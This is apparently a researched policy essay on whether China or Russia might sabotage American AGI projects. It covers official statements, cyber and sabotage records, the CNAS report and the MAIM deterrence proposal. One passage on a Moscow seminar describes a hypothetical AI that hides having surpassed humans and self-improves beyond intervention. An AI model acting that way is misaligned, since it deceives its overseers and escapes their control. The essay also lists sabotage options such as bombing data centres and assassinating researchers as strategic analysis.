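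In the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, former White House official Jacob Stokes looks at China's aims through four lenses and concludes that its approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

China's position on AGI is unclear partly because its researchers and its government differ. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan observes that China's technology leaders and researchers talk openly about AGI, while its policymakers don't seem focused on a race to build it. He finds this puzzling because Chinese and American officials largely agree about what is at stake in quantum computing, fusion and space. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese companies as playing "a different game"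 from American ones, although they too are rushing to build world-class models. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, agree that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but deny that it has given up on AGI. The two aims are easy to combine because they need much the same chips and models.

One official statement from 2026 comes close to describing the fear that the theory assumes, that a rival will use AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In March Jiang Bin, a Defence Ministry spokesman, said China opposes using a lead in AI to "pursue absolute military dominance" or undermine other countries' sovereignty, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. But Jiang was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted access to American companies' AI, and his main worry was algorithms that decide who lives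 and dies. He called for human control of weapons and international rules under the UN.

The Foreign Ministry has been more conciliatory. In June its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that AI does not belong to the great powers alone and should not slide into confrontation, according to *全球人工智能竞赛进入“中美争霸”？* (新京报, 2026). In August her colleague Lin Jian urged governments to drop their "zero-sum mentality" about AI. *China says nations free to choose AI models* (Sajid, 2026) adds that 29 countries had signed an agreement in Shanghai in July to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered there. Such an organization needs years to achieve anything, which suggests that Beijing thinks it has years. But founding one takes little effort, so Beijing might have done it whatever it feared.

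Public statements are imperfect evidence of what leaders believe. A government that expected to lose the race might keep quiet to avoid looking weak or to hide its preparations. But a government that wanted to deter the United States from building superintelligence would have to make a threat, and none of these officials did.

Chinese specialists don't sound desperate either. Editors at a Fudan University centre, commenting on a report about AGI, were most struck by its argument that the two rivals still have a limited but meaningful basis for cooperation. A less reassuring essay in China-US Focus questions the assumption that technology and commercial incentives drive AGI while governments merely support or regulate it. A Chinese leader who also doubted that assumption might treat an American company's breakthrough as the US government's own, as Chinese military researchers did with AlphaGo.

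Beijing's views could change quickly. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and 16 months later China published a national plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The match was only one reason for the plan, but a striking demonstration of AI can evidently get Beijing's attention.

The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024, and expects it to have over 1,000 by 2030. Analysts usually attribute the growth to American missile defences and precision weapons, and AI may have had nothing to do with it. But a larger force is harder to destroy in a first strike, with or without AI, so the build-up gives China some protection against a disarming strike, the threat that would give it the strongest reason to attack a rival's AI project.

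### What China could do

US agencies say that Chinese state hackers already have access to some of the networks that data centres depend on. In February 2024 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency reported that a group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had stayed inside some of them for at least five years. The targets made little sense for ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. In August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized web domains used by two hacking platforms. They said that QTFY, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had built the platforms and that hackers had used them against critical infrastructure. China's Foreign Ministry replied that the claim lacked evidence (Feng 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*).

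If the agencies are right, China could try to cut power to an American AI project. But hackers who get into a power company's office computers may not be able to reach the equipment that controls the grid. Some of the largest AI sites also generate part of their own electricity. And a blackout wide enough to stop several data centres would also hit hospitals and homes, so Americans would probably see it as an attack on the whole country.

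In July 2026 the think tank CSIS ran an exercise in which members of two congressional committees played Washington. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. Such an exercise is a sensible way to rehearse against China's usual methods. It reveals much less about whether Chinese leaders would attack to prevent American AGI, because past operations give the agent little evidence about that.

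China could also pressure Taiwan without bombing or invading it. Its coast guard could impose a quarantine by inspecting ships bound for the island and calling this customs enforcement. Most finished chips leave Taiwan by air, so the inspections would not stop them directly. But Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores only about two weeks' worth of natural gas, so a long quarantine could leave TSMC short of electricity. American data centres would meanwhile keep running on the chips they already had. Chinese forces practised blockading Taiwanese ports in October 2024 and December 2025.

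Limits on mineral exports are the only means of pressure that China has already linked to AI. China produces nearly all the world's gallium, which some chips need, and refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into the motors and magnets of chipmaking machines. In October 2025 Beijing announced that foreign companies would need its permission to sell many products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. It said it would review applications case by case if the buyer wanted the products for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. A month later it suspended the rules for a year as part of a trade truce. Beijing evidently understands that it can put pressure on the American AI industry through the industry's suppliers, but stockpiles and substitutes would give companies some time to adjust.

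China's missile forces are better suited to a war in the western Pacific than to an attack on a data centre in Tennessee. The DF-26 can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead about 4,000 kilometres, far enough to reach Guam. In 2023 the Pentagon wrote that China might be exploring intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. American commanders could mistake these for nuclear missiles. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, which would rule out a nuclear strike on a data centre, but nobody can verify the promise.

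| Means | How soon an American AI project would suffer | Main purpose so far |
|---|---|---|
| Access to infrastructure networks | Within hours, if the attack worked | Disrupting the United States in a crisis, according to US agencies |
| Pressure on Taiwan | After weeks or months | Forcing unification |
| Limits on mineral exports | After months | Answering American tariffs and chip controls |
| Missiles | Within an hour of launch | Nuclear deterrence, and a possible war over Taiwan |

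China would have all four means even if nobody had ever thought of AGI, so they are very weak evidence of its intentions towards AI projects. The nearest thing to an official threat came on 9 September 2026, when the Commerce Ministry warned of firm countermeasures if Washington used the dispute over distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) includes a translation of the statement, which also offers talks between the two governments. A commerce ministry's countermeasures are usually export controls or blacklists. None of these Chinese officials threatened to attack an American AI project.

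The American accusation that week was also about copying. US agencies named six Chinese companies and said the Chinese government very probably knew what they were doing, according to *中国外交部：中美都是AI大国 应加强合作* in 联合早报, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper. If the agencies are right, Beijing has a practical reason to leave American AI projects alone, because Chinese companies are learning from them.

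### What the CNAS report proposed

The public case for preparing to attack the other side's AI comes from Washington. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and asks what each government would do. He considers four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. The United States leads today, but he allows for a "surprise technological breakthrough" in China.

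Stokes describes options of increasing severity for the state that is behind. It could steal the leader's technology. It could also try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. The last option is bombing, which Stokes calls the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate, as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He notes that conventional bombs could destroy a data centre, but that using them would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. The nearest precedent is the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by American aircraft, which killed three people. Washington called it a mistake, but many people in China have never believed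 that.

The report's formal recommendations are milder, and neither they nor the executive summary mentions bombing. One of the nine is for policymakers to rehearse "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese attempt to build AGI. Another, which attracted less attention, is bolder in one respect, since it calls for the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. Twelve days after Stokes published this advice, US agencies were publicly accusing Chinese companies of extracting knowledge from American models.

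The proposal sounded more warlike as it spread. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, said that Stokes wanted the United States to consider strikes. Wilkins describes a call for "readiness drills" that could go as far as strikes. Wilkins also presents the United States as the "laggard state" in the passage on sabotage, though the description currently fits China better. TechRadar then presented the actions open to a laggard state as recommendations for the United States, and put the word "Bomb" in its headline. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry on the OECD's incident-tracking site, describes the whole report as "suggesting military strikes".

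The South China Morning Post's wording is closest to what Stokes proposed. At an online event on 3 September, he said that the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He also wanted officials to work out which sites they would attack and with what weapons, while weighing the risk of a general war. Stokes was advising them to prepare for a decision, without saying what it should be. Preparing can still make an attack more likely, because a president in a crisis is more likely to choose an option that officers have already planned.

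An exercise of this kind could just as easily expose the weaknesses of a strike. In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, described by Smith and colleagues, participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Their view of that advantage affected how seriously they considered responses that might help American AI but make a crisis less stable. An exercise that began with a list of targets would skip this question, which mattered most to them. A useful exercise would also cover an attack to protect an American monopoly on AGI. Burdette and Demelash consider such an attack more likely than one to stop a rival from reaching AGI first.

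Stokes himself gives one of the better arguments against a strike. He thinks AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because its government would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military power and influence, and might fail. If that took China several years, the United States could use the time to copy the technology or catch up, and would not need to strike. The argument for a strike is stronger if Chinese AGI would quickly lead to much more capable AI, but the United States would then have to act early, relying on some of its weakest evidence.

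### The reaction in China

The Global Times, a state-run newspaper known for its nationalism, called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It pointed out that Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official, had helped found CNAS, and warned that extreme ideas could move from think tanks into official policy. It promised that China would "not let this fantasy succeed", but did not say how. It also wrote that the report had raised a "preemptive strike", while other accounts use the word "preventive". "Preemptive" makes the proposal sound like a response to an imminent Chinese attack, but Stokes's scenario involves no such attack.

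Other Chinese outlets were equally hostile. The nationalist site Guancha (观察者网) ran an article titled *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), which also appeared on 华侨网, a site for overseas Chinese, as *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026). Both headlines call the proposal extremely reckless, a phrase taken from the American arms analyst William Hartung, who had warned that striking data centres because of how China might use them in future could start a war between two nuclear powers. 华侨网 acknowledges that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but says that discussing such an attack in public still poisons the atmosphere. For *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), the Shanghai news service 看看新闻 interviewed Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the city's AI research institute. The headline sums up his view as a sign that the Americans are getting desperate.

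Neither the Global Times nor 华侨网 quotes a Chinese official responding to the report. The Foreign Ministry was willing to criticise Washington over AI at the time. On 9 September Mao Ning told the United States to stop smearing China over distillation, and in the same answer said the two countries should cooperate more.

### Whether American talk gives Beijing a reason to prepare

A single think-tank report about attacking Chinese AI projects should not much change Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington is seriously planning to do so. Suppose Chinese intelligence puts that chance at 5 percent. Washington think tanks write about all kinds of wars, so such a report might appear in 90 percent of cases where serious planning exists and 60 percent of cases where it does not. On these invented figures, the report raises the estimate only to about 7 percent. A leaked Pentagon target list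 would be much stronger evidence. If such a leak would happen in 50 percent of cases with serious planning and 2 percent of cases without it, it would raise the estimate from 5 percent to about 57.

Even a 7 percent chance could justify some precautions. Chinese companies could keep copies of their model weights in several places and spread their computing over more sites. The government could put air defences around the largest data centres. These steps would make an American attack less attractive without threatening anyone. However, Americans who worry about secret Chinese progress might mistake a newly hardened site for the home of an AGI project.

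Preparations to retaliate are riskier. If Chinese planners decided they needed a way to hit American data centres in return, the cheapest would be secret access to the sites' power and cooling systems. American investigators who found the intruders could not tell whether China meant to retaliate or to strike first, because the same access would allow either. They already interpret Chinese access to power and water networks as preparation for an attack.

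China makes a similar complaint about the United States. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. Lin Jian cited the case in August 2026 as evidence that the United States was putting cyberweapons in place for large-scale destructive attacks, and said that Washington had never responded to the charge. A Chinese official who believes this would already suspect, without Stokes suggesting it, that the United States might sabotage a Chinese AI project. The CNAS report would mainly add that data centres might be among the targets.

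China's planning is much harder to see than America's. Stokes could publish his ideas and Hartung could call them reckless in the press, but a Chinese strategist who proposed bombing Colossus 2 would probably do so in a classified paper. The lack of a Chinese equivalent to the CNAS report is thus only weak evidence of restraint. It also leaves American officials guessing about Chinese plans that may not exist. Chinese officials can read detailed American proposals, although Washington may never adopt them.

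## Russia's motives and means

Oscar Delaney of IAPS suggests that Russia "may have more reason" than China to sabotage an American project because, unlike China, it cannot realistically hope to catch up with American AI. Hendrycks and colleagues predicted in TIME that neither Xi nor Putin would "stand idly by" if an American monopoly on power was imminent. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* adds that Moscow would not be reassured by American promises to use superintelligence peacefully. All three sources discuss Russia only briefly and are mostly about China.

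Several facts support Delaney's suggestion. Russia has no frontier AI project for the United States to wreck in return. Western governments have already imposed heavy sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, so they have fewer penalties left to threaten. Russia's standing as a great power depends largely on its nuclear weapons, so Russia would lose more than most countries if AI could defeat them.

Russia would gain less than China from delaying an American AI project, because it could not use the time to catch up. It could only hope that China overtook the United States, which would leave Russia sharing a 4,200-kilometre border with the most powerful state in the world. Russia could also avoid American retaliation by leaving any sabotage to China.

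### How far behind Russia is

Russian officials admit that their country is behind in AI. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in July 2026 that Russia's best models cannot compete with the leading American ones, according to the Russian news service NSN. He meant GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and the internet company Yandex's models. Reuters' *New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss* (2025) reports that Sberbank's deputy head, Alexander Vedyakhin, expects the gap in computing power to grow.

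Russia spends far less on AI hardware than American companies do. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) puts the combined Russian budget for AI hardware at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, and the planned capital spending of four American companies at $635 billion or more. The American figure includes buildings and other equipment, but even half of it would be over 100 times the Russian total. Russia's data centres have a total capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, about as much as one xAI campus near Memphis, and utilities around Moscow are refusing to connect new data centres.

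Russia aims to have one exaflop of computing power by 2030, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. That equals about 1,000 H100s at the precision usually used to train AI, or up to 30,000 at the higher precision used in scientific computing. Even 30,000 is less than half of what Huawei has at Horinger.

Chips are also getting harder to obtain. bne IntelliNews, citing tests and reporting by Novaya Gazeta Europe, says grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, and Russia's own AI chips are not due until about 2029 or 2030. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that even servers their makers call "sovereign" contain smuggled Western chips. Sberbank hopes to run GigaChat on Chinese chips but must compete for them with China's own internet giants, according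 to Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026).

Russian companies have therefore turned to Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The Novaya Gazeta tests found that every major Russian model except GigaChat is built on Qwen, from China's Alibaba. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that T-Bank, which adapted Qwen for its own models, says building on an existing model saves up to 90 percent of the cost. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Qwen and DeepSeek together processed about 35 percent of the text on Yandex's cloud platform in the first half of 2026. Yandex's own models processed 54 percent, but some of those started from Qwen's weights, so the share processed by models of Chinese origin is larger than 35 percent.

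This dependence weakens the motive for sabotage. As long as Chinese companies stay close to the frontier and publish their weights, Russia gets fairly advanced AI at little cost. Part of China's progress comes from distilling American models, so an attack that stopped American progress could also slow the supply of models to Russia. Russia could also steal models. KCSI's *If You Can't Beat Them, Steal* points out that a trained model can run on much less sophisticated hardware than was needed to train it.

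Neither relying on China's published models nor stealing a model would protect Russia from a decisive American advantage. Beijing could stop publishing its best models just as they became militarily important, and Russia has too few chips to run many copies of a stolen one. CSIS finds that Russia is focusing on practical uses of AI, including drones, rather than competing at the frontier. This policy is sensible if AI remains a useful tool, but it offers little protection against superintelligence.

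### What Russian leaders and strategists say

In September 2017, Putin made his best-known remark on AI, telling students that whoever led in it would rule the world (Meyer, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, 2017). He added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its knowledge if it led. In 2023 he warned that the West must not have a monopoly on AI, but the response he proposed was a more ambitious Russian AI strategy (Reuters, *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly*, 2023).

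On 26 November 2026, Putin largely took back his 2017 remark. He said that the situation had changed radically and that even the latest generation of AI no longer guarantees technological superiority, according to TASS's *President Putin’s key statements at AI Journey conference*. He also predicted that AI would become a public good that is "pointless and impossible to monopolize". Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports that he doubts the most advanced models will ever repay the banks that finance them.

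The speech may not show what Putin believes, because a leader whose country can't win the race to superintelligence has an obvious reason to call it overrated. But if he wanted to deter an American project to build it, he would probably not start by playing down its importance.

He did say that Russia must never allow anyone to use AI against its interests, but the danger he described was someone pressing a "button" that makes everything stop working. He connected this with foreign partners who had left Russian businesses stranded, according to the Russian news agency Interfax. He proposed that Russia build its own models.

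Dmitry Medvedev, the former president who is now deputy head of Russia's Security Council, sounds more worried. In March 2026 he wrote that the White House was counting on AI to put the United States ahead of other countries, according to Mail.ru's *Медведев заявил, что Трамп хочет добиться MAGA через ИИ*. The state news agency RIA Novosti quotes him as warning in the same article that a superintelligence need not obey rules against harming people. In September he wrote that corporate greed would prevent states from agreeing on rules for AI, and that people could only count on "the mercy of the victor", according to the newspaper Kommersant, but he did not say who the victor would be. Medvedev regularly makes nuclear threats against Western countries, but he made none here.

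Other Russians take AGI seriously too. Sberbank's head, German Gref, told senators that it could appear around 2030, according to the news site Lenta.ru. In *Future world and artificial intelligence technologies* (2025), the former diplomat Alexander Yakovenko expects further progress to have "serious geopolitical consequences". At a Moscow seminar described in PIR Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security* (2025), one speaker warned that an AI might hide that it had surpassed people and then improve itself too fast for anyone to intervene. She was worried about a loss of human control rather than about Washington controlling the technology.

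Russian specialists on nuclear strategy mostly discuss AI as one military technology among several. *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (Stefanovich, 2025) considers AI alongside hypersonic weapons, cyberweapons and military activity in space, and proposes ways to limit the instability they cause. *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability* (Nadibaidze and Miotto, 2023) compares how Russian and American policymakers talk about AI, because research on AI's technical effects reveals little about what nuclear powers believe.

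Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told a Moscow conference that Russia could ensure its nuclear security in an era of AI competition. Reuters' *Russia has nuclear advances for an AI era* reports his claim that recent work on deterrence would keep the country safe for decades. Officials have reasons to sound confident in public, but if Ryabkov means it, Moscow has little need to attack anyone's AI project. His reported remarks do not mention using force against one.

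### Hackers, arsonists and cables

Russia has more experience with destructive cyberattacks than almost any other state. Sandworm, a hacking unit of the military intelligence agency GRU, cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for several hours in December 2015. In 2017 it released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, some of it to Russian companies. Another agency, the SVR, hid a back door in software from the American company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The SVR used the back door for spying, but the same method could let a saboteur into an AI company.

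Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments have also accused it of a campaign of physical sabotage. Seth Jones of CSIS counted three Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. The Associated Press had counted 145 incidents by December 2025, but its count included cyberattacks, propaganda and spying. The evidence of Russian involvement varies from case to case.

| When and where | What happened | Evidence against Russia |
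|---|---|---|
| March 2024, London | Arsonists burned a warehouse holding aid for Ukraine | British courts convicted men working for the Russian mercenary group Wagner |
| May 2024, Warsaw | Fire destroyed a shopping centre with about 1,400 shops | The Polish government blamed Russian intelligence a year later |
| July 2024, Leipzig and Birmingham | Parcels caught fire at freight depots | European investigators blame the GRU |
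| November 2025, Poland | An explosion damaged the Warsaw–Lublin railway | Poland named two suspects, who had fled to Belarus |
| December 2025, Poland | Hackers damaged equipment at about 30 wind and solar sites | Researchers blame Russian state hackers but disagree about which group |

Many of the arsonists were amateurs whom Russian handlers had recruited online for small sums. Amateurs could damage a data centre's transformers, and Harris and Harris's figures suggest that this would cost little. But most of the targets were connected with the war in Ukraine, and none was an AI project. Russia would also find it harder to direct such recruits in Tennessee than in Poland.

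The parcel fires are some evidence that Moscow responds to warnings. Western officials suspected that the fires were a rehearsal for putting similar devices on aircraft bound for North America. The New York Times later reported that President Biden's aides had privately warned senior Russians that Washington would hold Moscow responsible for a disaster. The parcels apparently stopped after that.

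Undersea cables would be poor targets, despite the attention they attract. On 25 December 2024 the *Eagle S*, a tanker carrying Russian oil, dragged its anchor across the Gulf of Finland and broke a power cable and four data cables. Finland prosecuted three of the ship's officers, but a court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and nobody has publicly proved that Moscow ordered the damage. Cutting Atlantic cables would inconvenience an American AI company's European customers, but a training run inside the United States could continue.

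### Nuclear forces and the 2024 doctrine

Russia has about 4,300 nuclear warheads available for use, according to the Federation of American Scientists, roughly seven times as many as China. They are spread among silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers. An AI-assisted first strike would therefore have to destroy far more weapons in Russia than in China, which gives Moscow less reason than Beijing to fear being disarmed.

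Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine in November 2024. It says Russia might use nuclear weapons if enemy action against critical state or military facilities would disrupt a nuclear response. This clause, which also appeared in the 2020 doctrine, does not require a nuclear or even a physical attack, so a cyberattack on Russia's nuclear command system might qualify. The 2024 doctrine lowered the threshold for responding to a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, from a threat to the state's existence to a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity.

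Training a model in an American data centre meets none of these conditions. The clause on nuclear facilities covers attacks on them, not the development of an AI that might someday make such attacks possible. The doctrine separately lists military dangers that Russian deterrence is meant to counter, including missile defences, hypersonic weapons and strike drones, but it leaves out AI. Adding it would publicly signal that Moscow saw a rival's AI as a threat to its deterrent. The doctrine is still weak evidence of what Putin would do in a crisis, because its conditions are vague and the decision is his.

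### How Moscow responded to missile defence

Moscow has twice feared that American technology would weaken its nuclear deterrent. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a partly space-based shield against nuclear missiles. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called it an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union. Soviet intelligence was already searching for signs that the West was preparing a first strike.

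The Soviet Union responded to Reagan's missile defence programme with engineering and diplomacy. Its designers worked on their own space weapons and on countermeasures, which many Soviet scientists thought would cost much less than the shield. In 1987 they launched a test version of an orbital laser platform, but it failed to reach orbit. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan kept the programme in the laboratory, but Reagan refused. The next year he signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles even though the American programme was continuing.

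The fear returned after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002. Russia withdrew from another arms treaty the next day. Washington later planned missile-defence sites in Poland and the Czech Republic. In 2007 Putin offered to share a radar station in Azerbaijan as an alternative, and in 2008 President Medvedev threatened to station missiles in Kaliningrad.

In May 2012 the head of Russia's armed forces, General Nikolai Makarov, came close to openly threatening a preventive attack when he said that Moscow would decide to use "destructive force pre-emptively" if the situation got worse. The United States nevertheless opened missile defence bases in Romania in 2016 and Poland in 2024, and Russia attacked neither. In 2018 Putin unveiled several weapons designed to get past missile defences, including the Avangard hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

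Russia's response to American missile defence suggests that it would first respond to American AI with threats, offers of talks and new weapons. Its threats against China in 1969 followed a similar pattern. The precedent also suggests that a threat like Makarov's would not by itself mean that an attack was coming. But Moscow was reacting to what American defences might become, and never had to decide what to do about defences that could stop a full Russian attack. The United States still has only 44 interceptors designed to protect its own territory from long-range missiles, far too few to do so.

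Russia also had plenty of time, as Avangard entered service in December 2019, more than 17 years after the treaty ended. An intelligence explosion might leave it only months, although the weapons it has already built to evade today's defences could also help against defences designed by AI. They would help much less if AI could find Russian submarines or disable the command system.

Russia's response to missile defence is a better guide to whether it would attack openly than to whether it would attack secretly. Bombing a data centre in Tennessee would mean war with the United States, just as bombing a missile defence base in Poland would have meant war with NATO. Hiring criminals to burn out a transformer is much less dangerous for Russia, and it has taken such risks in Europe many times since 2022.

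## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

A state that fears a rival's AI project might be able to deter the rival with a believable threat of sabotage alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a national strategy on this idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They named their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed in return.

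Their paper makes two claims. It predicts that states will sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance, and it argues that governments can and should turn this danger into a stable deterrent. The advice could be bad even if the prediction is right, because sabotage might usually lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred the two claims, and a defender of the proposal who replied below their essay agreed that the paper could have been clearer.

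### The threat and its escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. This does not include the help AI already gives human researchers. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research.

Other states would have two reasons to fear a recursion. The leading state might use the resulting superintelligence to dominate them, or it might lose control of the AI, which could endanger everyone. Even the leader's allies might want the project stopped because of the second danger, which many specialists take seriously. In the 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

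The proposal's escalation ladder starts with covert sabotage and rises through open cyberattacks and physical strikes to broader hostilities, which could include attacks on targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that escalating slowly gives the target a chance to back down after each step and lets the attacker, who can't be sure what will work, try mild methods first.

In an essay for IAPS, Delaney lists harsher acts that China might consider, each of which he thinks is much less likely than the one before. They include hiring American criminals to blow up data centres, assassinating leading researchers and using tactical nuclear weapons. The last on his list is a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the United States.

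### Measures meant to keep the threat stable

An agreed escalation ladder would reduce misunderstandings. Governments would tell each other which projects they could not accept and how they might respond, so that a victim would be less likely to mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. They could do this through both official talks and meetings between experts.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want large data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Fewer deaths would make retaliation less likely, but would also make it easier to decide to attack. But companies have reasons to build near workers and existing power lines, and Colossus 2 is in the Memphis area.

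Transparency would let a worried government check a rival's work before attacking it. In a September 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the same nonprofit, mention ways to verify where chips are located and the use of AI to help inspect data centres. An AI inspector might be able to confirm what the chips were doing while revealing fewer of the owner's secrets than a human inspector would.

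The least intuitive measure is for states to leave their AI projects somewhat vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI development in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage any large underground data centre a rival tried to build. Delaney adds that supporters of MAIM should not want AI companies to adopt the strictest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that can still spy on a project and hack it has less need to bomb it.

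This advice conflicts with another part of the strategy, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. A lab that foreign spies can enter is also easier for criminals to rob. A company would have to keep out weaker attackers while staying open to Chinese intelligence, and no company is likely to choose that.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

If China fired nuclear missiles at the United States, American satellites and radar would detect them and show where they came from. Enough American submarines would survive to destroy China's cities. Washington would be responding to an attack already under way, not guessing what China might do in future. China knows this, so it has a very strong reason not to fire.

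Under MAIM, the threatened state has to act first. Suppose an American company began automating its research. China would have to judge, while the outcome was still in doubt, that the work could lead to American dominance. It would then have to choose a form of sabotage and hope it worked. The United States would then decide whether to retaliate.

| Question | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
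| What triggers the response? | A nuclear attack | A project that could lead to dominance |
| When does the response come? | After the attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
| How good is the evidence? | Usually very clear | Incomplete, especially about software |
| What does the response do? | Destroys much of the attacker's country | Damages or delays the project |
| What if the evidence is wrong? | A nuclear war by mistake | An unprovoked attack on a rival, and possibly a war |

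*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a simple formula for the nuclear case. Suppose a first strike disarms the rival with probability π and wins a prize worth V. If it fails, retaliation causes damage D. The strike itself costs I, and a state that waits keeps the peace, which counts as zero. The strike is worthwhile only if

πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0, or V > [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

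If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with even odds of success requires a prize worth more than 102. If the chance of success falls to 10 percent, the prize must be worth more than 910. Submarines and mobile missiles keep the peace by making a strike very unlikely to succeed.

In the model, a country with AGI under its control would dominate its rivals in every domain, so they could not retaliate afterwards. Without D, a 10 percent chance of success would justify the attempt for any prize worth more than 10. Waiting would also endanger the trailing state, which would share the damage if the leader lost control of its AI. On these assumptions, a threat can work only if rivals would carry it out before the project succeeds. But if nuclear forces survive superintelligence, as Fearon expects, the trailing state could still retaliate later and would have much less need to attack first.

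Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. MAD prevented war during the Cold War because each side could strike back after an attack, while MAIM depends on a constant threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and say they compared MAIM to MAD mainly to explain the idea. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can build a system they can verify, and they liken MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

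That comparison is more accurate than the one with MAD, but less encouraging. Years of threats did not stop Iran from enriching uranium, and the 2025 strikes set its program back only briefly and led to inspectors losing most of their access.

### Unclear red lines and poor visibility

Abecassis judges MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The rival must have to cross a red line to take the unwanted action, and the threatening state must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The state must also be credibly able and credibly willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival would gain, and the rival must weigh harms and gains when it decides what to do. He considers the lack of a usable red line the proposal's main weakness.

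Abecassis thinks a line drawn at fully automated research might come too late for a rival to respond. An earlier line would cover ordinary products, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. A company could also approach any line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often add new abilities after training it.

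He also finds the plan for inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspectors, but the threatening state may need those inspectors to know when the rival has crossed the line. It could instead threaten assets unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival let inspectors in, but governments tend to resist such blackmail.

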